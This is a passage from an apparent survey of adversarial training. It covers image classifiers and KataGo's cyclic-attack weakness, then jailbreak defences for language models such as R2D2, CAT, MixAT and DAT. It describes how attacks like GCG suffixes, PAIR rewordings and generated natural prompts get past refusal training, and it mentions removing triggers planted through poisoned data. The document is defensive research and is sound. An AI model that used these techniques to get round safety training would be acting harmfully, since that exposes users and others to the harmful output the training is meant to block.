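| $\ell_\infty$ (4) | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| $\ell_\infty$ (16) | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| $\ell_\infty$ (32) | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| $\ell_2$ (2,400) | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| $\ell_\infty$ (16) and $\ell_2$ (4,800) | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

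Training against one norm clearly helped against other attacks. However, raising the $\ell_\infty$ budget from 4 to 32 improved the score against $\ell_\infty$ changes but lowered the mean for the reserved attacks by a quarter, so a defender who tested only with $\ell_\infty$ attacks would think the model was getting safer. Training against $\ell_2$ changes carried over better, and adding $\ell_\infty$ attacks to it made almost no difference. Even the best mean was far below the specialists' scores, which were all above 80.

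In a 2023 revision of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues moved to the full ImageNet dataset and a larger set of attacks, eight of which form the main test. The new attacks include Wood (which overlays rings like wood grain), Kaleidoscope (which adds coloured polygons) and Pixel (which makes the image blocky). The main score is now the average accuracy under the eight attacks.

| Model and training | Unaltered images | $\ell_\infty$ attack (4) | Mean of eight attacks | Worst of the eight |
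|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, $\ell_\infty$ (8) | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, $\ell_2$ | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ViT-base, $\ell_\infty$ (4) | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, ordinary | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

DINOv2, which was trained on a very large collection of images without adversarial training, has the highest mean accuracy. ConvNeXt-V2-large has no robustness to $\ell_\infty$ changes, yet its mean is nearly twice that of the $\ell_\infty$-trained ResNet-50. Larger models and better pre-training therefore seem to help against unforeseen attacks, though they hardly help against norm-bounded ones. However, an attacker who can choose among the eight attacks would reduce DINOv2's accuracy to at most 14.2% and ConvNeXt-V2-large's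 to zero.

Kaufmann and colleagues also combined $\ell_\infty$ training with PixMix, which blends training images with other pictures. On CIFAR-10, this raised mean accuracy under unforeseen attacks from 37.3% to 45.1% and accuracy on unaltered images from 89.3% to 91.4%. Training on a thousand times more images, produced by a generative model, brought mean accuracy under these attacks to about 51%.

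Training and testing with a single norm is still common. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses four high-performing robust ImageNet classifiers in its main experiments. All four were trained on three-step PGD attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4, and the paper reports their robust accuracy against attacks with the same budget.

### Training on several attacks at once

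The obvious way to widen coverage is to train on more kinds of attack. With $k$ attacks $A_1,\dots,A_k$, the defender can minimise the average loss or the worst loss:

$$L_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}L(\theta,A_i(x),y)\qquad\qquad L_{\max}=\max_{i}L(\theta,A_i(x),y)$$

Suppose one model has losses of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 2.0 under four attacks, and another has a loss of 0.8 under each. Minimising the average loss selects the first model (0.65 against 0.8), but an attacker who can choose among the attacks would do far more damage to it. Minimising the worst loss selects the second model. Both methods run every attack on every image, so training time grows with the number of attacks. Picking one attack at random at each step takes less computation.

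Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, compared these options on CIFAR-10 using four attacks: $\ell_\infty$ changes, $\ell_2$ changes, a spatial attack that warps the image and an attack that shifts its colours. The "Any of four" column counts an image as correct only if all four attacks fail on it. The last column gives results for a perceptual attack, explained below, that none of these networks was trained against.

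| Training | Unaltered | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | Spatial | Colour | Any of four | Perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Random attack | 85.2% | 22.0% | 23.4% | 1.2% | 46.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Average loss | 86.8% | 39.9% | 39.6% | 20.3% | 64.8% | 14.7% | 1.1% |
| Worst loss | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |

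As in the example, minimising the average gave good results on the two norms and poor ones on the spatial attack, while minimising the worst loss made the results more even. Accuracy on unaltered images fell only slightly. But the network that did best against the four known attacks classified only 1.1% of images correctly under the perceptual attack, so adding attacks to the list did not prepare it for one that was not included.

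Kaufmann and colleagues report that learning which noise to train on, with the aim of covering several norms, raised mean accuracy under their unforeseen attacks on CIFAR-10 from 21.4% to 51.1%. But they also list means of 41.5% and 45.8% for networks of the same design trained against one norm, so the method's advantage may be much smaller than the first comparison suggests.

### Training against a learned perceptual distance

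Laidlaw and colleagues tried to replace the list with one broad set, containing every change too slight for a person to notice. Nobody has a formula for this set, so they approximated it with LPIPS, a measure of distance that uses a neural network. An image produces a pattern of activity in each layer of the network. After rescaling, the patterns form one long list of numbers $\phi(x)$, and the distance between two images is

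$$d(x_1,x_2)=\lVert\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\rVert_2$$

To check the approximation, they showed people pairs of images for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the share of people who saw a difference correlated closely with the LPIPS distance computed using AlexNet, an older image classifier ($r=0.94$).

Perceptual adversarial training uses the ordinary objective with $U(x)=\{z:d(x,z)\le\varepsilon\}$. Projecting a point back into this set is hard, because its boundary depends on a neural network. The training attack therefore subtracts a penalty from the loss whenever the image moves too far, and looks for the $z$ that maximises

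$$L(\theta,z,y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;d(x,z)-\varepsilon\big)$$

The version used in training is fast but sometimes exceeds the limit. A slower version, used for testing, adjusts $\lambda$ and ends with a projection. It is the perceptual attack in the last column of the table above.

With distance measured by AlexNet, the trained network kept 27.8% accuracy against any of the four CIFAR-10 attacks, compared with 21.4% for the best network trained directly on them, and training took a quarter of the time. On the spatial attack alone, it reached 64.5%, compared with 53.9% for a network trained specifically against that attack. But its accuracy fell to 71.6% on unaltered images and to 28.7% under $\ell_\infty$ changes. Measuring distance with the network being trained instead gave 82.4% accuracy on unaltered images and 21.9% against any of the four attacks.

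Results on ImageNet-100 were similar. The best perceptually trained network kept 32.5% accuracy against any of five attacks, compared with 12.3% for $\ell_2$ training and 0.5% for $\ell_\infty$ training. Accuracy on unaltered images was 72.6%, 75.3% and 81.7% respectively.

Laidlaw and colleagues explain the improvement by comparing distances. Equally visible changes of different kinds can have very different norms, so a norm ball that covered them all would be too large to train on. The LPIPS distances of these changes are similar, so a moderate radius covers most of them. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal point out that the other attacks in the test therefore lie largely inside the perceptual set, even though the network had not trained on those specific attacks. The experiment is good evidence for choosing a better set, but weaker evidence that robustness extends beyond whatever set the defender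 chooses. Plainly visible changes, such as a sticker, remain outside the perceptual set.

The network also did not become very robust to attacks within the manipulation set used in its training. The slower perceptual attack, with AlexNet used to measure distance, reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9.8%. On ImageNet-100, no network kept more than 2.4% accuracy.

### Limiting variation in the model's features

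Dai and Mittal distinguish two approaches for a defender who knows the attacker's set only roughly. The defender can approximate the set better, as perceptual training does, or make the model smooth, so that its loss rises slowly when an attack falls outside the assumed set.

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal developed the smoothness approach from a bound on specification error. They split a classifier into a feature extractor $h$, which turns the input into a list of numbers, and a final part $g$, which turns those numbers into class scores. The variation of $h$ over a manipulation set $N$ is the greatest distance between the features of any two inputs in the set, averaged over the data:

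$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2\Big]$$

Let $L_S$ and $L_T$ be the expected worst-case losses over the assumed set $S$ and the true set $T$, and suppose $T$ contains $S$. Then

$$L_T-L_S\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

- $V(h,T)$ is how far the attacker can move the features.
- $\sigma$ is the most that the class scores can change when the features move by one unit.
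- $\rho$ is the most that the loss can change when the scores move by one unit.

The bound holds because the worst input in $S$ and the worst input in $T$ both belong to $T$, so their features are at most $V(h,T)$ apart on average. Their losses differ by at most $\rho\sigma$ times the distance between their features, so the expected losses differ by at most $\rho\sigma V(h,T)$. If $\rho=1$, $\sigma=2$ and $V(h,T)=0.3$, the true attacker can raise the expected loss by at most 0.6 more than the assumed attacker can.

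The defender can't measure $V(h,T)$ without knowing $T$, so the theory also requires an "expansion function" $s$, for which $V(h,T)\le s(V(h,S))$ for every extractor in the family and $s(v)$ goes to zero as $v$ does. Where such a function exists, making the features vary little over $S$ also limits how much they vary over $T$. For example, if $h$ is linear and $T$ is a norm ball with twice the radius of $S$, the variation doubles, so $s(v)=2v$. If $S$ contains only the original input, $V(h,S)$ is always zero however large $V(h,T)$ is, so in general no such function exists.

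For deep networks, the support is only experimental. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal measured variation in 315 saved versions of CIFAR-10 networks for several pairs of norm-ball sets. In each case, a straight line with a fairly small slope bounded the variation over the larger set. They warn that the bound can be loose and say they don't know whether an expansion function exists for neural networks.

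In training, they add variation over $S$ to the usual objective:

$$\min_{f=g\circ h}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}L(f(x'),y_i)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x'')\rVert_2\Big]$$

PGD finds the second maximum by moving two copies of the image at once. The table shows results for one CIFAR-10 network design. In the last column, the attacker can choose among larger $\ell_\infty$ changes, larger $\ell_2$ changes, the spatial attack and the colour attack.

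| Assumed set | Penalty on variation | Unaltered images | Assumed set | Spatial attack added | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | No | 88.5% | 66.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| $\ell_2$ | Yes | 85.2% | 67.4% | 34.4% | 11.8% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | No | 82.8% | 47.5% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | Yes | 72.9% | 48.8% | 18.6% | 12.6% |

The penalty preserved robustness to attacks within the assumed set and greatly improved robustness to attacks outside it, especially the spatial attack. The accuracy lost on unaltered images varied between networks. If all errors are equally harmful, the penalty reduces the $\ell_2$ network's total errors once about 22% of inputs are unforeseen attacks of the strongest available kind. For a larger network trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 85.9% to 72.7% and accuracy against any attack rose from 1.1% to 14.7%,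 so the penalty reduces total errors only when such attacks make up more than about 49% of inputs.

Adding the penalty to perceptual training looks better still. With a smaller radius than before, it raised accuracy against any of the four CIFAR-10 attacks from 2.1% to 24.9% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images only from 86.6% to 85.1%. Accuracy under the perceptual attack jumped from 2.2% to 29.7% when the penalty weight increased from 0.05 to 0.1. Masked gradients can also produce such a jump, so an attack designed against the penalty would be a useful check.

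Kaufmann and colleagues tested both methods with their own attacks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Mean accuracy was 22.6% for the best norm-trained network, 26.2% for perceptual training and 29.5% with the penalty added. Both methods improved accuracy, but by much less than on the attacks their designers had used.

### Repeated patching of a Go program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues found that KataGo, a Go program, is vulnerable mainly to a "cyclic" attack. KataGo's stones form a ring around a small enemy group, and the program fails to detect that the ring is about to be captured. The attack beat KataGo even when it used up to ten million steps of search, called visits, for each move. Human players understand this weakness. Go would also seem an easier place to build a robust system, because a program can resist unusual opponents without playing worse against ordinary ones.

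In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The attackers could query the defended network but not see its weights.

KataGo's developer had already adopted one of the defences. From December 2022, some of the games KataGo played against itself for training, at most a few tenths of a percent, started from positions with a cyclic threat. The resulting networks defended well against the original attacker.

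Tseng and colleagues designed the second defence, which repeats attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, they trained the defender until its results stopped improving, with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained the attacker against the improved defender.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer instead of the convolutional network that KataGo uses. A convolutional network builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, so KataGo might have learned a local rule that fails on large rings. The transformer reached roughly the level of top human players.

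| Defence | New attacker | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Attacker trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
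| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo plays at a superhuman level with as few as 64 visits, so all these defenders except the transformer were far stronger than any person in ordinary play. The gift attack, which was new, leads KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from this attack and from the newer cyclic one to the training games. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic attacker, which formed a larger ring and won most of its games against the May 2024 network.

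The nine rounds did improve the defender. Each version soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained on, and the final version also beat all the earlier attackers. The separately trained attacker almost never won once the defender searched more deeply. But that attacker had needed less than 5% of the defender's training computation to win 81% of games at 512 visits. The last attacker in the series had needed 26% of that computation to win 42% of games at the much deeper search.

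Nearly all the successful attackers used some form of the cyclic attack, varying the size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human player. The defender had learned to recognise the examples it had seen without learning the general fact that a ring of stones can be captured. Patching the defender round by round can therefore continue for a long time without removing the underlying weakness.

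The failure came from the search, which produced only one attacker with one style of play in each round. The set itself was well specified, since the rules of Go define exactly which moves an attacker can make. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attacker takes little computation, and suggest that training against a large and varied enough collection might make a Go program fully robust. In their nine rounds, however, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. They propose faster ways to generate attacks, including relaxed adversarial training, and training methods that use a population of different opponents. They suspect that self-play is part of the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself rarely faces a strategy that it would not choose.

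### Judging a defence by how fast it recovers

Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples*, draw a different conclusion from results like these. They cite a broad comparison of image defences in which the best method kept only 3.3% accuracy under its worst attack. They argue that a single model is unlikely to withstand every future attack, so a defence should include a way to update the model quickly, and researchers should judge it partly by how well the updates work. They call this goal "continual adaptive robustness" when the defender learns how each new attack works.

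Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, give the simpler definition. Let $K(t)$ be the set of attacks that the defender knows about at time $t$, and let $h_t$ be the model in use. Its loss at that time is the worst over all known attacks:

$$\mathcal{L}(h_t,t)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{P\in K(t)}L\big(h_t(P(x,y,h_t)),y\big)\Big]$$

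The defender chooses a grace period $\Delta t$ and two limits, $\delta_{\text{known}}<\delta_{\text{unknown}}$. The defence meets the standard if, at every time $t>0$,

$$\mathcal{L}(h_t,t)\le\begin{cases}\delta_{\text{unknown}} & \text{if the defender discovered any attack less than }\Delta t\text{ ago}\\ \delta_{\text{known}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the loss is measured as an error rate, a company might accept 70% errors under attack during the first week after an attack is discovered and 40% after that. The 2024 version also limits errors on unaltered inputs, and it applies the looser limit while an attacker knows an attack that the defender does not.

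Existing methods meet the standard only if its limits are generous. Retraining from scratch on all known attacks is slow and so requires a large $\Delta t$. Keeping one broadly trained model takes no time but requires a high $\delta_{\text{known}}$. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues instead fine-tune the current model for 10 passes through the data, compared with 100 in the initial training. If they fine-tune only on the new attack, the model loses some robustness to old ones.

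To reduce this loss, they penalised the distance between a model's class scores for an original image and for its attacked version. They proved that the difference between a model's losses under two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of these distances for both attacks, plus a sampling term that shrinks with more data. Unlike the earlier bound, this one does not require either manipulation set to contain the other. In experiments that introduced $\ell_2$, spatial and colour attacks in sequence, the penalty raised accuracy against all of them together by 5.48 percentage points. In fine-tuning tests over many pairs of attacks, the gain reached 7.85 points.

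In these experiments, the defender receives working code for each new attack, but a company whose system is under attack may have only the altered inputs, without the originals or the right answers. Dai, Xiang and colleagues consider this a harder problem, partly because an attacker who knows that the model learns from such inputs can submit inputs that damage it.

A defender who never catches up can also meet the standard. If new attacks appear more often than once every $\Delta t$, the looser limit always applies. KataGo's developer was in a similar situation, since each set of added positions dealt with the known attackers, but a new attacker then succeeded.

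A more basic objection is that the update comes too late for the first victims. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a day and succeed 70% of the time until the update is ready. A one-week grace period allows 4,900 successful attacks. In the 2025 definition, the week begins only when the defender discovers the attack, so a month of undetected use at the same rate would add 21,000. The bounds for learning from a live attacker have a similar weakness, which matters more in some uses than in others. Dai, Xiang and colleagues list social media filters and face authentication among the uses for resilient defences. A filter that misses a harmful post can remove it later, but updating a face scanner does not recover money that an impostor has already taken.

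## Adversarial training of language models

Someone who wants harmful text from a language model can type almost anything, so the manipulation set contains nearly every prompt, whereas an opponent in Go is limited to legal moves. Defenders can't search such a set, so the main methods of adversarial training for language models differ in what they search instead.

### What changes with text

An image classifier has to keep giving the right label when the input changes slightly, whereas a language model has to avoid harmful replies whatever the prompt is. Hu and colleagues therefore treat a prompt as a possible trigger for a harmful reply and do not require its meaning to stay fixed. Because errors are defined by the output, a huge manipulation set is less of a problem than it is with images, where a large enough change alters the correct label. Training also has to reward useful answers to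 harmless requests, because a model could otherwise meet the requirement by refusing every prompt.

A "small change" is also not well defined for text. Replacing "Python process" with "person" in "How do I kill a Python process?" makes it a very different request, while translating a request changes every word but preserves its meaning. A defender therefore has no obvious equivalent of the norm ball.

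The search is also slow, because PGD works poorly on text, which consists of separate tokens (words or pieces of words). An attacker who adds 20 tokens to the end of a request, from a vocabulary of 32,000, has about $10^{90}$ options. The Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) attack uses gradients to suggest replacements for the tokens in this suffix and then tests them. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) report in *HarmBench* that GCG takes 20 minutes to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters.

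They also introduced the training objective that later methods adapted. Each harmful request $x$ comes with a harmful reply $y^-$ and a refusal $y^+$. In the version that Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) use in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, the attacker looks for the input that makes the harmful reply most likely,

$$z^*=\arg\max_{z\in S(x)}\log p_\theta(y^-\mid z)$$

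and the defender solves

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y^-\mid z^*)-\log p_\theta(y^+\mid z^*)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)\big]$$

The first expectation makes the harmful reply less likely and the refusal more likely. The second, taken over ordinary conversations $(x_u,y_u)$, keeps the model useful. Because the search targets one harmful reply, it can miss a prompt that produces equally harmful text with different wording.

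### Training on discovered prompts

The most direct approach is to search for real prompts. An earlier attempt with a fixed collection of harmful prompts had failed, so Mazeika and colleagues designed R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which keeps attacking the current model:

1. It maintains a pool of 180 harmful requests, each with an attack suffix.
2. Before each weight update, it draws eight of them and improves their suffixes with five steps of GCG.
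3. It trains the model to refuse the results, along with ordinary conversations.
4. Every 50 updates, it resets a fifth of the pool so that the attacks stay varied.

Reusing old suffixes saves most of the computation, but 500 updates still took 16 hours on eight A100 processors. GCG succeeded against the trained model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, then one of the most robust open models.

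R2D2 searches a set that contains only suffixes. Mazeika and colleagues trained against GCG because it was the most effective attack on robust models, and this helped somewhat against every other attack they tried. The gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the whole request. Mazeika and colleagues suggest training on several different attacks at once.

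### Perturbing token embeddings

Continuous adversarial training (CAT), which Xhonneux and colleagues proposed, avoids the search over tokens. It keeps the text and changes the numbers in each token's embedding $E(x_i)$:

$$S(x)=\{(E(x_1)+\delta_1,\dots,E(x_n)+\delta_n):\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\varepsilon\}$$

PGD can search this set in ten steps. The whole training took at least 299 times less computation than R2D2.

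This set leaves out many of the attacks that the defender cares about. It excludes adversarial suffixes, for example, because they make the prompt longer, while a perturbation keeps the number of embeddings the same. The radius was only 5–10% of the average size of an embedding, so even swapping one token for another would probably take a larger change. The loss that CAT finds is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the loss under real prompts. The defender hopes that a model that refuses throughout this small region has learned to recognise the request more reliably.

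Experiments partly support that hope. Xhonneux and colleagues tested CAT on five models, and it made all of them more robust on average to attacks that use real prompts, although PAIR still often succeeded against two of them. The same fine-tuning without perturbations gave no robustness, so the gain depends on training against attacks. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but the p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only about four models.

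Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer an explanation for a much simpler model. Their transformer is linear, and its prompt consists of $N$ solved regression problems and one unsolved one. The attacker changes the last $M$ solved problems by up to $\rho$ each. Training with perturbations of size $\varepsilon$ in the embeddings gives a robust risk of at most

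$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. A larger $\varepsilon$ lowers the bound. If the singular values are 2 and 0.5, for example, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1 reduces $\sum_i\sigma_i^4/(\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4)$ from 257 to about 15.

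This shows that robustness to perturbed embeddings can carry over to altered inputs, but those inputs are numbers that change by small amounts, so the theorem does not cover rewriting a request. The singular values are also those of the trained model, so they may change with $\varepsilon$.

The bound is lower when the singular values are similar, so Fu and Wang modified CAT to penalize variance among them. The results on six real models were mixed. On Vicuna-7B, the penalty raised a measure of answer quality from 36.7% to 65.1%, while GCG's success rate rose from 12.6% to 16.4%. On Llama-3.1-8B, answer quality fell from 45.7% to 29.7%. All these runs used the same $\varepsilon$, so they did not test the theorem's main prediction.

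### Perturbing internal activations

Latent adversarial training is a form of relaxed adversarial training in which the attacker may move the state of a hidden layer, $h(x)$, to any nearby state $h(x)+\delta$. Casper and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. Their attack raises the loss without aiming at a particular harmful reply. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, the method sometimes helped a text model forget hidden triggers planted by poisoned training data. Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) then developed a targeted version to remove persistent harmful behaviour.

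Hidden layers may suit this search better than embeddings because they represent a text's meaning more abstractly. Two very different wordings of a request may produce similar hidden states, so a small region could cover both. But as with any relaxed search, the region may miss states that real attacks produce and include others that no prompt can produce.

In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) tested the targeted method on 40 harmful requests with seven kinds of prompt, and counted a model as failing on a request if any of the prompts succeeded. A published Llama3-8B model trained this way failed on 40% of the requests, compared with 90% for the original model. When they repeated the training with the public code, the failure rate was 67.5%. On another model, Zephyr-7B, they could not find settings that gave both robustness and usefulness. The most robust version answered only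 32% of easy multiple-choice science questions correctly, down from 81%.

### Combining rewordings with perturbations

The same team's own method, MixAT, searches around reworded requests as well as the originals. Let $R(x)$ be a collection of persuasive rewordings of a harmful request, which another language model can write cheaply. MixAT searches

$$S(x)=\{x'+\delta : x'\in R(x),\;\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon\}$$

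where $x'+\delta$ means perturbing the embeddings of $x'$. Half of the training batches use rewordings and half use the plain request. The rewordings supply large changes that a small ball around the original would miss, and the perturbations cover the neighbourhood of each one.

The table shows results for Zephyr-7B. The PAP attack supplies the rewordings. "Any attack" covers all seven kinds of prompt. The last column gives the share of requests the model answered in XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to detect needless refusals.

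| Training | GCG | PAP | PAIR | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 0.0% | 65.0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 5.0% | 40.0% | 42.5% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Rewordings only | 55.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Rewordings and CAT, separately | 10.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
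| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 2.5% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

R2D2 and training on rewordings each stopped the attack used in training but failed against others. Perturbing the rewordings worked better than training on the two kinds of attack separately. Adding GCG suffixes improved robustness further but raised the estimated cost of training from about $11 to $80. Preparing all the attacks in advance on the original model made the result clearly worse. On Llama3-8B, the failure rate under any attack rose from 25% to 52.5%. This is consistent with the weakness that Nasr and colleagues found in defences trained on fixed collections of attacks.

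With 40 requests, each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. Results for the same attack can also vary greatly between tests. Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded 40% of the time against R2D2 and 10% of the time against CAT on Zephyr-7B, nearly the reverse of the figures in the table.

### Natural prompts missing from the training data

Hu and colleagues argue that these methods focus on optimisation error and neglect data-approximation error, a form of sampling error that remains when the training prompts do not represent the natural prompts that could lead to harmful replies. A natural prompt that draws a harmful reply from one model often works on many, because the models learned from similar text, whereas a GCG suffix exploits the peculiarities of one model and usually fails on others.

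Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), addresses both errors:

1. It starts from harmful replies in HarmBench's training data.
2. For each reply, a diffusion language model generates 1,000 prompts that could plausibly have led to it. An ordinary language model predicts a reply from a prompt, but a diffusion model learns prompts and replies together and can also work backwards.
3. It tries these prompts on the model that it will train and keeps the 16 most effective for each harmful behaviour, 1,600 in all.
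4. It runs CAT on those prompts, with a radius so large that only the number of search steps limits the perturbation.

A theorem supports the second step. Suppose the robust loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, and let $\tau$ be the average total variation distance between the generated prompts and the natural prompts for a harmful reply. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The robust risk on generated prompts then differs from the robust risk on natural ones by at most $2M\tau$. With $M=1$ and $\tau=0.1$, the difference is at most 0.2. Hu and colleagues assume a bound on $\tau$ but do not measure it. Keeping only the most effective prompts also moves the training data away from the distribution in the theorem.

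The tests used Llama3-8B and 100 harmful behaviours. "Random edits" means up to 1,000 scrambled versions of the request. The "natural prompts" come from a diffusion model, and the attack counts as successful if any one of them works. The "best of all" column also includes PAIR and repeated plain requests.

| Training | GCG | Random edits | Natural prompts | Best of all | Harmless requests answered |
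|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Generated prompts, no inner search | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

CAT reduced GCG's success rate to 4% but still failed on 88% of behaviours under natural prompts. MixAT with GCG suffixes had failed on only 15% of requests in its designers' tests of the same model, but here natural prompts alone made it fail on 77%. DAT's failure rate was 36%, less than half of MixAT's. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, DAT failed on 18% of behaviours and MixAT on 75%.

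The fifth row shows why the inner search is necessary. The model trained without it resisted natural prompts better than DAT did, but random edits broke that model on 88% of behaviours.

Training on more varied prompts also helped. As the number of prompts per behaviour rose from 1 to 16, the success rate of natural prompts fell from 54% to 22%. The effectiveness of the training prompts mattered too. Training on the 16 least effective prompts for each behaviour left a success rate of 61%, higher than the 54% left by training on one effective prompt.

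DAT improved substantially on prompts generated with the same technique as its training data, but it did slightly worse than CAT against GCG. Hu and colleagues did not test the past-tense and translated requests that motivated their work, so it is unclear whether the method closes the gap for natural language in general or mainly for text generated by diffusion models.

### More weight on the hardest examples

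WARDEN, which Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) present in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, leaves the attack unchanged and alters how training combines the losses. An ordinary average gives every example the same weight, so a few requests that still break the model may have little influence. The main term in WARDEN's objective is

$$t\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{L_i/t}\Big)$$

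which gives example $i$ a weight proportional to $e^{L_i/t}$. If four examples have losses of 0, 0, 0 and 2, the hardest gets 25% of the weight in an average, 71% with $t=1$ and 95% with $t=0.5$. Training adjusts $t$ as it proceeds.

On Mistral-7B, this lowered the average success rate of four attacks from 10% to about 6% for CAT, and from 44.1% to 20.6% for a variant of CAT that needs no ordinary conversations. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that emphasising the hardest known examples does not guarantee robustness to very different attacks. They did not test against PAIR or the natural prompts that broke CAT.

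### Transfer between attacks on text

Studies of harmful replies depend on a judge to decide whether an attack succeeded. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, avoid this dependence by studying models that score text. These include retrievers, which find passages relevant to a query, rerankers, which order those passages, and reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training. Most of the paper's attacks succeed if an irrelevant passage or a worse answer scores higher than a better one.

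They trained models against one type of attack at a time and tested them against several. The table shows results for rerankers. The middle columns give the average number of edits an attack needed, with failures counted as 512, so higher is better. The inserted-sentence attack succeeds if adding an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage raises its score. Ranking quality is on a scale from 0 to 100.

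| Trained against | Typos and word swaps | Gradient-guided token swaps | Fluent word swaps | Inserted sentence succeeds | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1% | 61.5 |
| Typos and word swaps | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0% | 62.1 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8% | 61.5 |
| Embedding perturbations | 168 | 76 | 91 | 20.1% | 62.2 |
| Inserted text | 112 | 52 | 83 | 0.2% | 61.9 |
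| All four | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.3% | 62.4 |

Training against one kind of edit helped against the others, and even training on simple typos protected well against gradient-guided swaps. Training on edits didn't help much against inserted sentences. Training on inserted text nearly eliminated that weakness but made the reranker slightly easier to fool with edits. Training with embedding perturbations, the basis of CAT, protected modestly against edits and hardly at all against insertion. Training on paraphrases did little for any type of model.

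Transfer also depended on the model's task. In reward models, training on inserted text raised the average number of typos an attack needed from 98 to 163, more than training on embedding perturbations did.

Combining the four methods gave the broadest protection, although training on a single attack sometimes worked better against that attack. The models remained vulnerable, and attacks with up to 512 edits still fooled the combined reranker in 81–95% of cases.

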